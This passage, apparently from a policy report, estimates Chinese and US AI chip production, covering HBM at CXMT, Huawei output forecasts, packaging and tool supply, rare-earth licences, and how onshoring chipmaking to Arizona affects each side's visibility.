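The same controls would give Chinese toolmakers customers. A fab that can buy from ASML will nearly always do so, because ASML's machines are faster and have a better yield. Chinese toolmakers cannot find out what is wrong with their machines if no one uses them. After earlier US controls, Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools had very strong sales. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limits on immersion machines might slow China but would not stop it, and that the bill would speed up work on domestic tools. Dassen has an interest in making that argument, since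 ASML estimates that a full ban on servicing would cost it 14 to 15 percent of its revenue.

Stockpiles delay both effects of a ban on sales. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban that began in early 2027 might not force them to adopt Chinese machines until about 2030. A ban on servicing would work much faster. *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that a servicing ban matters more than a sales ban because chipmaking tools wear out quickly without constant maintenance. IO+ estimates that yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months without servicing.

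A servicing ban would probably cut Chinese output, but it would also make that output harder to estimate. ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and Chinese technicians would keep the machines running with whatever parts they could find. If outsiders knew only that uptime had dropped from 50 percent to somewhere between 25 and 50 percent, they would estimate the output of the 180 imported machines at 162,000 to 324,000 wafers a month. That range is wider than the uncertainty the 25 Chinese machines planned by the end of 2027 would cause.

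## When China could make its own high-bandwidth memory and packaging

China will probably make its own HBM years before it can make advanced chips on its own lithography machines. Outsiders would then lose foreign sales records, their best evidence of Chinese AI chip output. Packaging records are already of little use because Chinese companies have packaged chips on a large scale for decades.

### How HBM is made, and why it was easy to count

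HBM starts as ordinary DRAM dies on a wafer. To stack them, the manufacturer has to run vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through the silicon. It etches deep holes into the wafer, fills them with copper and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. Then it glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres to expose the copper on the back, and cuts it into dies. The vias take up a lot of space. SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits into each square millimetre of an HBM3 die, compared with almost 0.3 for one of its ordinary DRAM dies (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

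The manufacturer tests the dies and stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die that connects them to the processor. Each layer adds a bond that can fail and ruin the stack. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks will work. If 95 percent succeed, those figures fall to 66 and 54 percent.

This difficulty has kept the number of suppliers small. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Anyone with those three companies' sales records could work out how many HBM stacks Chinese buyers had received.

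In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM, the first time it had applied such a rule to the whole of China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. That made the count less useful. Legal sales of advanced stacks should now be zero, so the suppliers' books cover the old Samsung stockpile but contain little about current supply. Smugglers have shipped partly assembled modules through third countries, and Chinese companies have then removed the HBM and put it on their own chips.

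### Where Chinese HBM stands

CXMT is the Chinese company closest to making HBM in quantity. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. They checked the 2025 figure against CXMT's filings, which show that ordinary memory brought in about 99 percent of its revenue that year.

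Wang and colleagues estimate a 25 percent yield for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, assuming that 35 percent of dies work and 70 percent of stacks survive assembly. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the next generation, at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

Reports disagree on whether CXMT has started making HBM3E. In September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) repeated a report that small-scale production had begun. In October, a Reuters source expected limited production to begin within two months. Both could be right if CXMT had made only trial batches by September. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* uses the industry term for such batches, "risk production", meaning production before the process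 is fully qualified.

Huawei has announced two memory types of its own, HiBL 1.0 for the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but has not disclosed who makes them. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) describes the 950PR's memory as 112 gigabytes of HBM, whereas Epoch AI thinks it is a slower type. If Huawei makes 750,000 950PR chips in 2026 and their memory is HBM, they would need the equivalent of 3.5 million 24-gigabyte stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million that year, so China would already be making far more HBM than outsiders believe. Epoch AI's explanation is more likely, because the 950PR has only 40 percent of the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

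Several smaller companies could add to the supply, but outsiders know little about them:

- XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced anything.
- Fujian Jinhua sells about 90 percent of its ordinary memory to Huawei. It belonged to a Huawei-led group that aimed to mass-produce the older HBM2 by 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*.
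- SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory company, is building a DRAM plant with Huawei, according to unconfirmed reports in it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push*. The plant would process 140,000 wafers a month, but one analyst doubts that SwaySure's process could make HBM.
- YMTC was developing TSV packaging in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV* (2025).

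### Forecasts of Chinese HBM

ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* reported in 2025 that CXMT aimed to produce HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026. If Reuters' source is right, it will only just do so. HBM3 has gone less well. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilise supply, and saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 altogether.

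In July 2026, 박 reported a much slower forecast, that CXMT would find it hard to mass-produce HBM3 or HBM3E within two to three years. That would put mass production in 2028 or 2029, while the more optimistic reports suggest 2027. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can sell HBM3E even if only 25 percent of what it makes is usable. At that yield, CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of stacks.

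Forecasts of capacity have been less accurate than forecasts of technology. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which follows CXMT as closely as any outside firm, expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year. Ten months later, Wang and colleagues at the same firm estimated that CXMT had about 1 percent of the world's HBM wafer supply in 2025, so the forecast was far too high even though it looked less than five months ahead.

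### What Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce

Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates to project Huawei's output through 2028. It treated each estimate as the rate CXMT would reach only at the end of the year, and allowed five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI also assumed that Huawei would get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers competed for it. It assumed that XMC would make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. XMC would then provide about 12 percent of Huawei's Chinese HBM in 2026, though its production line may not have produced any HBM.

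| Case | Huawei's output, H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Under 4% of 23 million |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, rapid Chinese expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

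Huawei trails Nvidia because it has less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and its chips get less computing speed from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much speed from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028 the HBM gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in speed per gigabyte rises to 9 times, which leaves Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Memory then accounts for much less of Huawei's disadvantage, and its weaker chips for more. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's.

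The case that relies only on Chinese HBM understates what China could make without foreign memory, because it leaves out the 750,000 units of the 950PR, whose memory could also come from CXMT. Adding them brings the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100e, or a little over 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no other Ascend chip with this kind of memory, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

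Smuggling helps Huawei but does not close the gap. Epoch AI's 2028 smuggling scenario would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls a flow that large implausible.

Epoch AI's 2030 scenario is rough. It assumes China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications nobody outside Huawei knows. Epoch AI gives no production figure for 2031, when Huawei hopes stacked logic dies will match the transistor density of a much more advanced process.

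### The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compared Huawei and Nvidia by multiplying assumed numbers of chips by each chip's speed. It did not model memory supply. Its median case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its high case doubles all three. The table converts these chip counts at the rates used for Epoch AI's figures.

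| Huawei's output, H100e | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, median case | 310,000 | 640,000 | 1.0 million | None |
| Council, high case | 620,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | None |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 530,000 | 880,000 | None | None |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | None | 120,000 | None | Just under 1 million |

In the high case, Huawei's output falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, the share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent.

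The Council's high case of 800,000 chips is the better guide to 2025. SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate that high, and IDC later agreed, though the Council described its figure as double the highest public estimate. The Council seems to have confused SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure with its much lower 2026 forecast. The author, Chris McGuire, was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and a weak Huawei supported his argument. Even so, his high case agrees with Epoch AI that Huawei would make only about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

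Both estimates leave out other companies. The Council calculated that Cambricon could add 12 percent to Huawei's total in its high case and that Google could add 34 percent to Nvidia's. Including Cambricon and Google would lower the Chinese share by about a sixth.

On these projections, outsiders who missed half of what Huawei made from Chinese HBM in 2028 would miss about 500,000 H100e. That is only 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output that year, but as much as the covert project in Plan A's scenario would need. By 2030, the top and bottom of Epoch AI's scenario differ by 6 million H100e, 12 times what that project would need.

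### Lines that can switch from ordinary memory

Epoch AI's projection depends on how many of CXMT's wafers go to HBM. CXMT makes HBM dies and ordinary memory from the same kind of DRAM wafer, so it could change that number without building another fab. If a factory could make only HBM, outsiders could estimate its maximum output from its size and equipment, and that limit would hold until the owner expanded the factory. For CXMT, the only firm limit is its entire DRAM capacity, which is much larger than the part that goes to HBM.

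If an HBM wafer holds 500 dies, it would provide about 15 finished eight-layer stacks at SemiAnalysis's yields. The table shows what CXMT could support in a full year if all of those stacks go into 950DTs, which need four each and are about half as fast as an H100. It is based on the 350,000 wafers a month that CXMT is likely to have at the end of 2026, before packaging losses.

| Share of wafers used for HBM | HBM wafers a month | Stacks a year | Chips supported, H100e |
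|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 30,000 | 5.4 million | 0.7 million |
| 20% | 70,000 | 12.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 175,000 | 31.5 million | 3.9 million |

The top row is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2026. Switching another 11 percent of CXMT's wafers to HBM would more than double the number of chips that Chinese HBM could support, without any new construction visible to satellites. SemiAnalysis also concludes that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. The 500 dies are an assumption, and if yields rose to 50 percent, every output in the table would double.

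CXMT could not switch to HBM overnight because it would need extra machines to etch and fill the through-silicon vias (TSVs), thin the wafers and add bumps. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting a DRAM line, so the industry measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers those tools can handle. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes TSV etching machines that US controls do not cover, so its sales records might reveal a conversion. But CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, before it needed most of them.

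CXMT also has a financial reason not to switch lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. It gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, which also currently earns higher margins. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to convert lines anyway, because the Chinese government wants more AI chips. A government decision could therefore change HBM output quickly, and an analyst who studied only CXMT's profits would not predict the change.

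The change would barely be visible in CXMT's accounts. Two million stacks of 24 gigabytes would be worth about $720 million at $15 a gigabyte. CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $40 billion, so the HBM would have been less than 2 percent of it.

Prices may be a better signal. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card in September 2026, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, and Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for smuggled HBM. They would have little reason to pay that much if CXMT were secretly making plenty. Growing demand could also explain part of the rise, so prices can indicate a shortage but not how many stacks China makes.

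Large orders give another partial check. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 950DT was not due to go on sale until the last quarter of 2026, so Huawei may deliver many of those 320,000 in 2027.

### Packaging

Wherever the DRAM wafers come from, someone has to stack the dies and then mount the stacks beside the logic dies. CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that it should be ready by the end of 2026 and handle about 30,000 units a month, but doesn't specify whether a unit is a wafer or a stack. If units are wafers, the plant's capacity matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of CXMT's HBM capacity, and it could produce about 450,000 stacks a month at the yields above. If units are stacks, it would produce a fifteenth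 of that.

Even a correct figure for the Shanghai plant would not set an upper limit on China's total. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for other companies for decades, and SemiAnalysis reports that JCET and Tongfu are building TSV and stacking capacity for CXMT's wafers. Tongfu has made HBM samples with CXMT, but its filings mention only ordinary DRAM and flash packaging. SJSemi packages the HBM that XMC is developing for Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations could not determine how many of Huawei's Ascend chips had been packaged in China.

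Foreign companies still make many of the tools, and Epoch AI lists which of them US export controls cover.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Under US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Partly |
| Bonding wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
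| Joining dies to wafers without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Of these suppliers, the Dutch company Besi gives outsiders the most regular figures, because it specialises in bonding tools and reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, its unit orders for hybrid (solderless) bonders more than doubled. EV Group, an important supplier of machines that join whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts.

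Besi's sales are a poor guide to Chinese AI chip production for now. Huawei is using solderless bonding to stack logic dies in its phone processors starting in 2026, but its first Ascend AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. YMTC also uses the technique for flash memory, so a jump in orders before 2030 is more likely to reflect phones or flash than AI chips. Chinese suppliers are also entering the market. Naura introduced a solderless bonder in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are developing machines for HBM assembly.

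Package counts will also become a less reliable measure of computing power as Huawei's chips grow. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's newer process would make transistors only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. An outsider who counted 500,000 packages but did not know which model they held could be wrong about their computing power by a factor of four.

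### The order in which foreign records lose their value

| Input | What happens | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies from TSMC | Huawei uses up its stock | Mid-2026, on SemiAnalysis's forecast |
| Packaging | Chinese firms do the work, and only tool sales remain | Already |
| HBM | Chinese stacks replace the foreign stockpile | 2027 on the faster forecasts, 2028–2029 on the slower one |
| Etching and deposition tools | Chinese suppliers take over half the home market | 2028, on Bernstein's forecast |
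| Immersion DUV machines | Chinese machines print 7-nanometre chips at scale | Early to mid-2030s, on the AI Futures Project's forecast |
| EUV machines | China has commercial machines of its own | After 2036, on UBS's forecast |

The date for HBM depends on the stockpile as well as on CXMT. According to Epoch AI, foreign memory makes up about 73 percent of the HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips, by gigabytes. Most of it comes from the stockpile, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year. If smuggling then stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei would have about three times as much Chinese HBM as smuggled HBM, even if CXMT's output didn't grow. If 박's slower forecast is right, Huawei would make few chips with HBM in 2027 and 2028, and most of their memory would be smuggled.

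Once Chinese HBM replaces foreign supply, the number of logic dies that SMIC and Huawei's own fabs can make becomes the best remaining upper limit on output, though a loose one. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic capacity, compared with 300,000 with the Chinese HBM supply that SemiAnalysis forecast. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) reports that at least six other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for SMIC's most reliable 7-nanometre process, and that yields on SMIC's newer processes are around 20 percent. These constraints imply a limit below 5 million, but to estimate Huawei's share, an outsider would still need to know how SMIC divided its wafers among those customers.

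## What moving chip production to the United States would hide from China

If American companies had their AI chips made in Arizona instead of Taiwan, China would lose some of its evidence about US output at about the time the United States was losing its foreign records of Chinese output. On this view, onshoring would narrow the gap between what each country can see of the other's output. This is mostly inference, as is the matching claim about China.

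Moving chip production to the United States would hide only some information from China, because some records depend on where a factory is and others on which company owns it. When production moves to Arizona, the finished chips no longer appear in Taiwan's export records, but TSMC still reports the revenue.

### What China can learn now

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month. Investors therefore knew before TSMC's quarterly call that its June 2026 sales were 68 percent higher than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). TSMC gives more detail each quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.72 billion and its 2-nanometre process brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

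These figures include the Arizona plants, because TSMC owns them. Its accounts also give the profit or loss of its larger subsidiaries. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Arizona fab is already contributing to profits.

Outsiders also have a good idea of how full TSMC's factories are. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have run close to or above 100 percent since late that year, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). When a line is full, anyone who knows its capacity also knows its output. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity to be 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It cites an estimate that AI chips will use about 60 percent of the year's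 output.

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells, but estimates can be very detailed. IFP estimates that it sold 791,000 H100s and H200s combined in the third quarter of 2024, 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the quarter after that. Cloud companies' accounts are a less precise guide. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, but that includes buildings and power as well as chips.

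China could also use the limit on its own purchases to estimate US chip shipments. A January 2026 US rule caps exports of H200-class chips to China at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimated that the cap would allow 787,000 to 1 million H200s, which implies US shipments of about 1.6 million to 2 million. If Washington refused a licence because sales had reached the cap, Chinese buyers could double the number they had bought to calculate US shipments.

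Company accounts are least useful for chips that a cloud company designs for itself. Google does not sell most of its TPUs as chips, so analysts rely more on news from the factories, which comes largely from Taiwan. According to CNAS, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because TSMC could not package enough chips.

Taiwan also publishes monthly export statistics by product and destination. These show the value of servers shipped to the United States, but they do not separate AI servers from others. They also count parts sent to Mexico for assembly as exports to Mexico.

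Chinese intelligence agencies presumably collect information in Taiwan too. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 64 people prosecuted in 2024 for spying for China, many of them current or former soldiers. Those cases are weak evidence of what China knows about chip production.

China is already losing some of its ordinary business contact with TSMC because of US rules, even without factories moving. Until November 2026, some Chinese chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and as customers they presumably heard about prices, waiting times and spare capacity. New US rules took effect on 19 November. TSMC then told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*.

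### Chinese parts in American data centres

Chinese companies supply many of the parts around the chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) lists transformers, generators, backup power supplies and copper cables among the parts that US data centres buy from China. Chinese companies also sell optical modules, which carry data between servers as light, and the circuit boards on which the chips sit. Two of the best-known suppliers, Zhongji Innolight and Victory Giant, are listed in Shenzhen.

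A supplier can estimate the whole market from its own orders, but only roughly. Suppose a Chinese company sells 8 million optical modules to US data centres in a year. If it has 40 percent of the market and each AI chip needs 2.5 modules, US data centres installed 8 million chips that year. If its share could be anywhere from 35 to 45 percent and each chip might need two to four modules, the total could be anywhere from 4.4 million to 11.4 million. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in ChinaTalk's range for all of China's compute.

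Power equipment is even less precise evidence, because a transformer supplies power to a building regardless of which chips are inside. It can give earlier warning, though, since builders order it before the chips arrive.

According to Harris and Harris, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. Its monthly revenue is therefore another rough indicator of how many servers the world is building, wherever they are assembled, though it doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

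### What rare-earth licences reveal

China can also get information from foreign companies through its export licences for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and some chipmaking materials. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven of the 17 rare earths. Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry wants detailed, verifiable information about the end use and end user. The Chinese supplier files the application, but the foreign customer has to provide most of this information.

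Some companies have had to reveal much more. Western businesses told the Financial Times that the ministry asked for production information and confidential customer lists, according to The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*. In the press report *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage*, people who had seen the forms described requests for product photographs, manufacturing diagrams and, in some cases, three years of past production figures and three years of projections.

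Chipmakers have to answer these questions too. US chipmakers waited months for new licences for scandium, one of the seven metals, according to the Reuters report *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (Telegraph India). Many had bought it through suppliers in other countries, but China requires applicants to name the end user, so buying through a middleman no longer hides the buyer from China.

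Scandium is a poor way to count AI chips. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel told Reuters that US chipmakers use it mainly in components for 5G phones and base stations. A three-year production forecast from a company that makes motors for chip factories would be more useful, because it could show how many new production lines TSMC was planning.

A broader set of rules would give the ministry much more information. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain goods made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry would judge applications one by one when the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for the tools and materials used to make those chips. The notice treats Taiwan as foreign, so a European company sending parts to TSMC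 could have had to explain the shipment to Beijing.

The value threshold might exempt many complete machines. A $90 million lithography machine would have to contain $90,000 worth of the listed metals to meet the threshold. A magnet or motor sold separately could meet it easily.

China suspended these broader rules for a year in November 2025, in MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licences still apply. The broader rules could return if the trade truce fails. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China has already warned of countermeasures against new US restrictions on its access to AI chips.

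China would keep this source of information if a factory moved from Taiwan to Arizona, because the buyer would still need the same materials and the same licence. It would lose the source if the buyer switched to different materials. TSMC has asked suppliers about motors without rare earths, although the talks are at an early stage, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard, *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026).

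### What the American plants will make, and when

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and is still increasing production. The second will make 3-nanometre chips, according to *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona* from ABC15, a Phoenix television station. The rest of the campus is further from production.

| TSMC Arizona | State of progress in 2026 | Volume production |
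|---|---|---|
| First fab, 4 nm | Increasing production | Already |
| Second fab, 3 nm | Building finished, equipment due from the fourth quarter | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027 | Mid-2028, if it takes as long as the second |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way in July | No date |

In December 2022, TSMC said that the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. It had originally planned 20,000 a month for the first, which would leave about 30,000 for the second. If TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity elsewhere stayed at the level IFP expects for the end of 2026, the second fab would provide 13 to 18 percent of the company's 3-nanometre total. TSMC may have changed these plans since.

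TSMC's longer-term plans are much bigger. In July 2026, it added $100 billion to its Arizona investment, bringing the total to $265 billion. TechSpot expects that total to pay for 10 fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC gave no construction dates for the new plants. An earlier HotHardware report, *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants*, relied on unnamed supply-chain sources, and TSMC has not confirmed those numbers.

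TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, which has 13 of the nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants the company is developing worldwide, according to Observer. In April 2025, before the latest increase, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona.

Chip packaging will take longer to move to the United States than wafer production. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the expected total, according to IFP. Amkor, a US packaging company, plans to start production at a new Arizona plant in early 2028.

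Other US projects matter less for AI chips so far. Samsung is building a fab in Taylor, Texas, where it has a contract to make chips for Tesla. Intel makes its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona, starting with laptop processors. For memory, Micron is building DRAM fabs in Idaho and plans to package HBM in the United States. SK Hynix plans to begin making HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028. These dates come from company announcements in 2024 and 2025 and may have changed.

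### Following one chip

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. Suppose TSMC finishes such a wafer in Phoenix and flies it to Taiwan, where TSMC joins the chips with HBM from South Korea in CoWoS packages. A server maker then builds them into a rack for an American data centre.

A chip fabricated in the United States and packaged in Taiwan may be easier for China to count than one made entirely in Taiwan. Its wafer appears in US export and Taiwanese import statistics, while a wafer moved between TSMC buildings in Taiwan appears in no trade data. But trade categories are broad, and an analyst would still need a price to convert dollars into wafers. China would lose what it could learn from people at the Taiwanese fab, but it could still learn from those at the packaging plant.

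Suppose TSMC makes the wafer in Arizona, Micron supplies HBM from an American plant, Amkor packages the chip nearby and a server maker assembles the rack in Texas. The chip would no longer appear in Taiwan's customs data. Its memory wouldn't appear in South Korea's export data either, though the DRAM dies would if SK Hynix made the HBM in Indiana with dies from Korea.

| Evidence available to China | Arizona wafer, packaged in Taiwan | Made wholly in the United States |
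|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | Remains | Remains |
| Nvidia's and cloud companies' accounts | Remain | Remain |
| Taiwanese trade statistics | Remain, and now show the wafer arriving | Lost |
| South Korean memory exports | Remain | Lost, unless the dies are Korean |
| Intelligence from Taiwan | Mostly remains | Weaker |
| Sales of Chinese parts to US data centres | Remain | Remain until US companies replace the parts |
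| Rare-earth licences | Remain | Remain while factories use Chinese materials |

Intelligence from Taiwan would weaken but not disappear, because TSMC plans production for all its plants from its headquarters there. A well-placed source in Taiwan could still learn how many wafers Arizona makes.

Revenue alone would still give a fairly narrow range for the number of chips Nvidia sold. IFP reports H200 prices from $27,000 for Chinese buyers to $34,000 on the US online market. If every buyer paid a price in that range, an outsider who knew the H200 revenue could estimate the number sold within a factor of about 1.3. Big customers negotiate discounts, so the real range is wider.

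China would lose the most visibility into US AI compute if a company both made and used its own chips. Elon Musk plans a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. He hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he says the schedule is very uncertain. Musk wants Terafab to run its own plants, but Wei says TSMC would have to operate any factory it developed with Terafab. The output would show up in TSMC's revenue if TSMC ran the factory, but if Terafab ran it and sent the chips to Musk's own data centres, outsiders might see only what it cost to build.

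### How much less China would know

Suppose China can estimate US-aligned output made or packaged in Taiwan to within a range whose top is 1.2 times its bottom. Also suppose its range for chips made wholly in the United States is wider, with a top between 1.5 times (the current figure for Google's TPUs) and 3 times its bottom. The table gives the same ratio for total output, assuming the errors in both parts go in the same direction.

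| Share of output made wholly in the US | US part known within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 1.37 | 1.62 | 2.01 |

The United States would still know less about China than China would know about the United States. Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of 4.4, more than twice the highest ratio in the table. Even estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of 1.5.

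China will probably lose almost no visibility before 2028, because Arizona's wafers will still go to Taiwan for packaging. The top row is a generous guess for 2028 and 2029, when the first American packaging and HBM plants should start up. For the middle row to happen, TSMC would have to complete its Arizona plans, and American packaging and memory plants would have to keep pace with its wafers, which seems unlikely before the early 2030s. Nobody has announced plans that would move 60 percent of production.

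Onshoring therefore narrows the visibility gap a little, and later than Chinese self-sufficiency widens it. In the faster forecasts, Chinese HBM replaces foreign supply in 2027, before any Korean company opens an HBM plant in the United States.

The loss looks larger when counted in chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026. If the top of a range centered on that figure is 1.2 times the bottom, the range is 4.2 million H100e wide, and if it is 1.39 times the bottom, the range is 7.5 million wide. The extra 3.3 million is more than all the compute China appears to have held at the end of 2025.

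### Production for the US government

Disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so they cover commercial production better than government production. If a US agency secretly bought chips from Nvidia, the sale would still add to Nvidia's revenue, and the wafer order would add to TSMC's. China could estimate total production about as well as before but would not know where those chips went. This would be true whether TSMC made them in the United States or Taiwan.

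A factory that worked only for the government could be harder to count, because it might have no sales to report. US securities law also lets agencies, with the president's authority, exempt companies from some record-keeping rules on national security grounds. The best-known programme so far is a 2024 US award to Intel of up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the government in secure facilities. That is only about a tenth of the $25 billion to $35 billion that TechSpot says it costs to build and equip one 2-nanometre fab.

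A dedicated fab would also be difficult to hide completely. Building one takes two to four years and requires EUV machines from ASML, which reports its sales by region, so China might know that the United States had bought more machines than its commercial fabs seemed to need.

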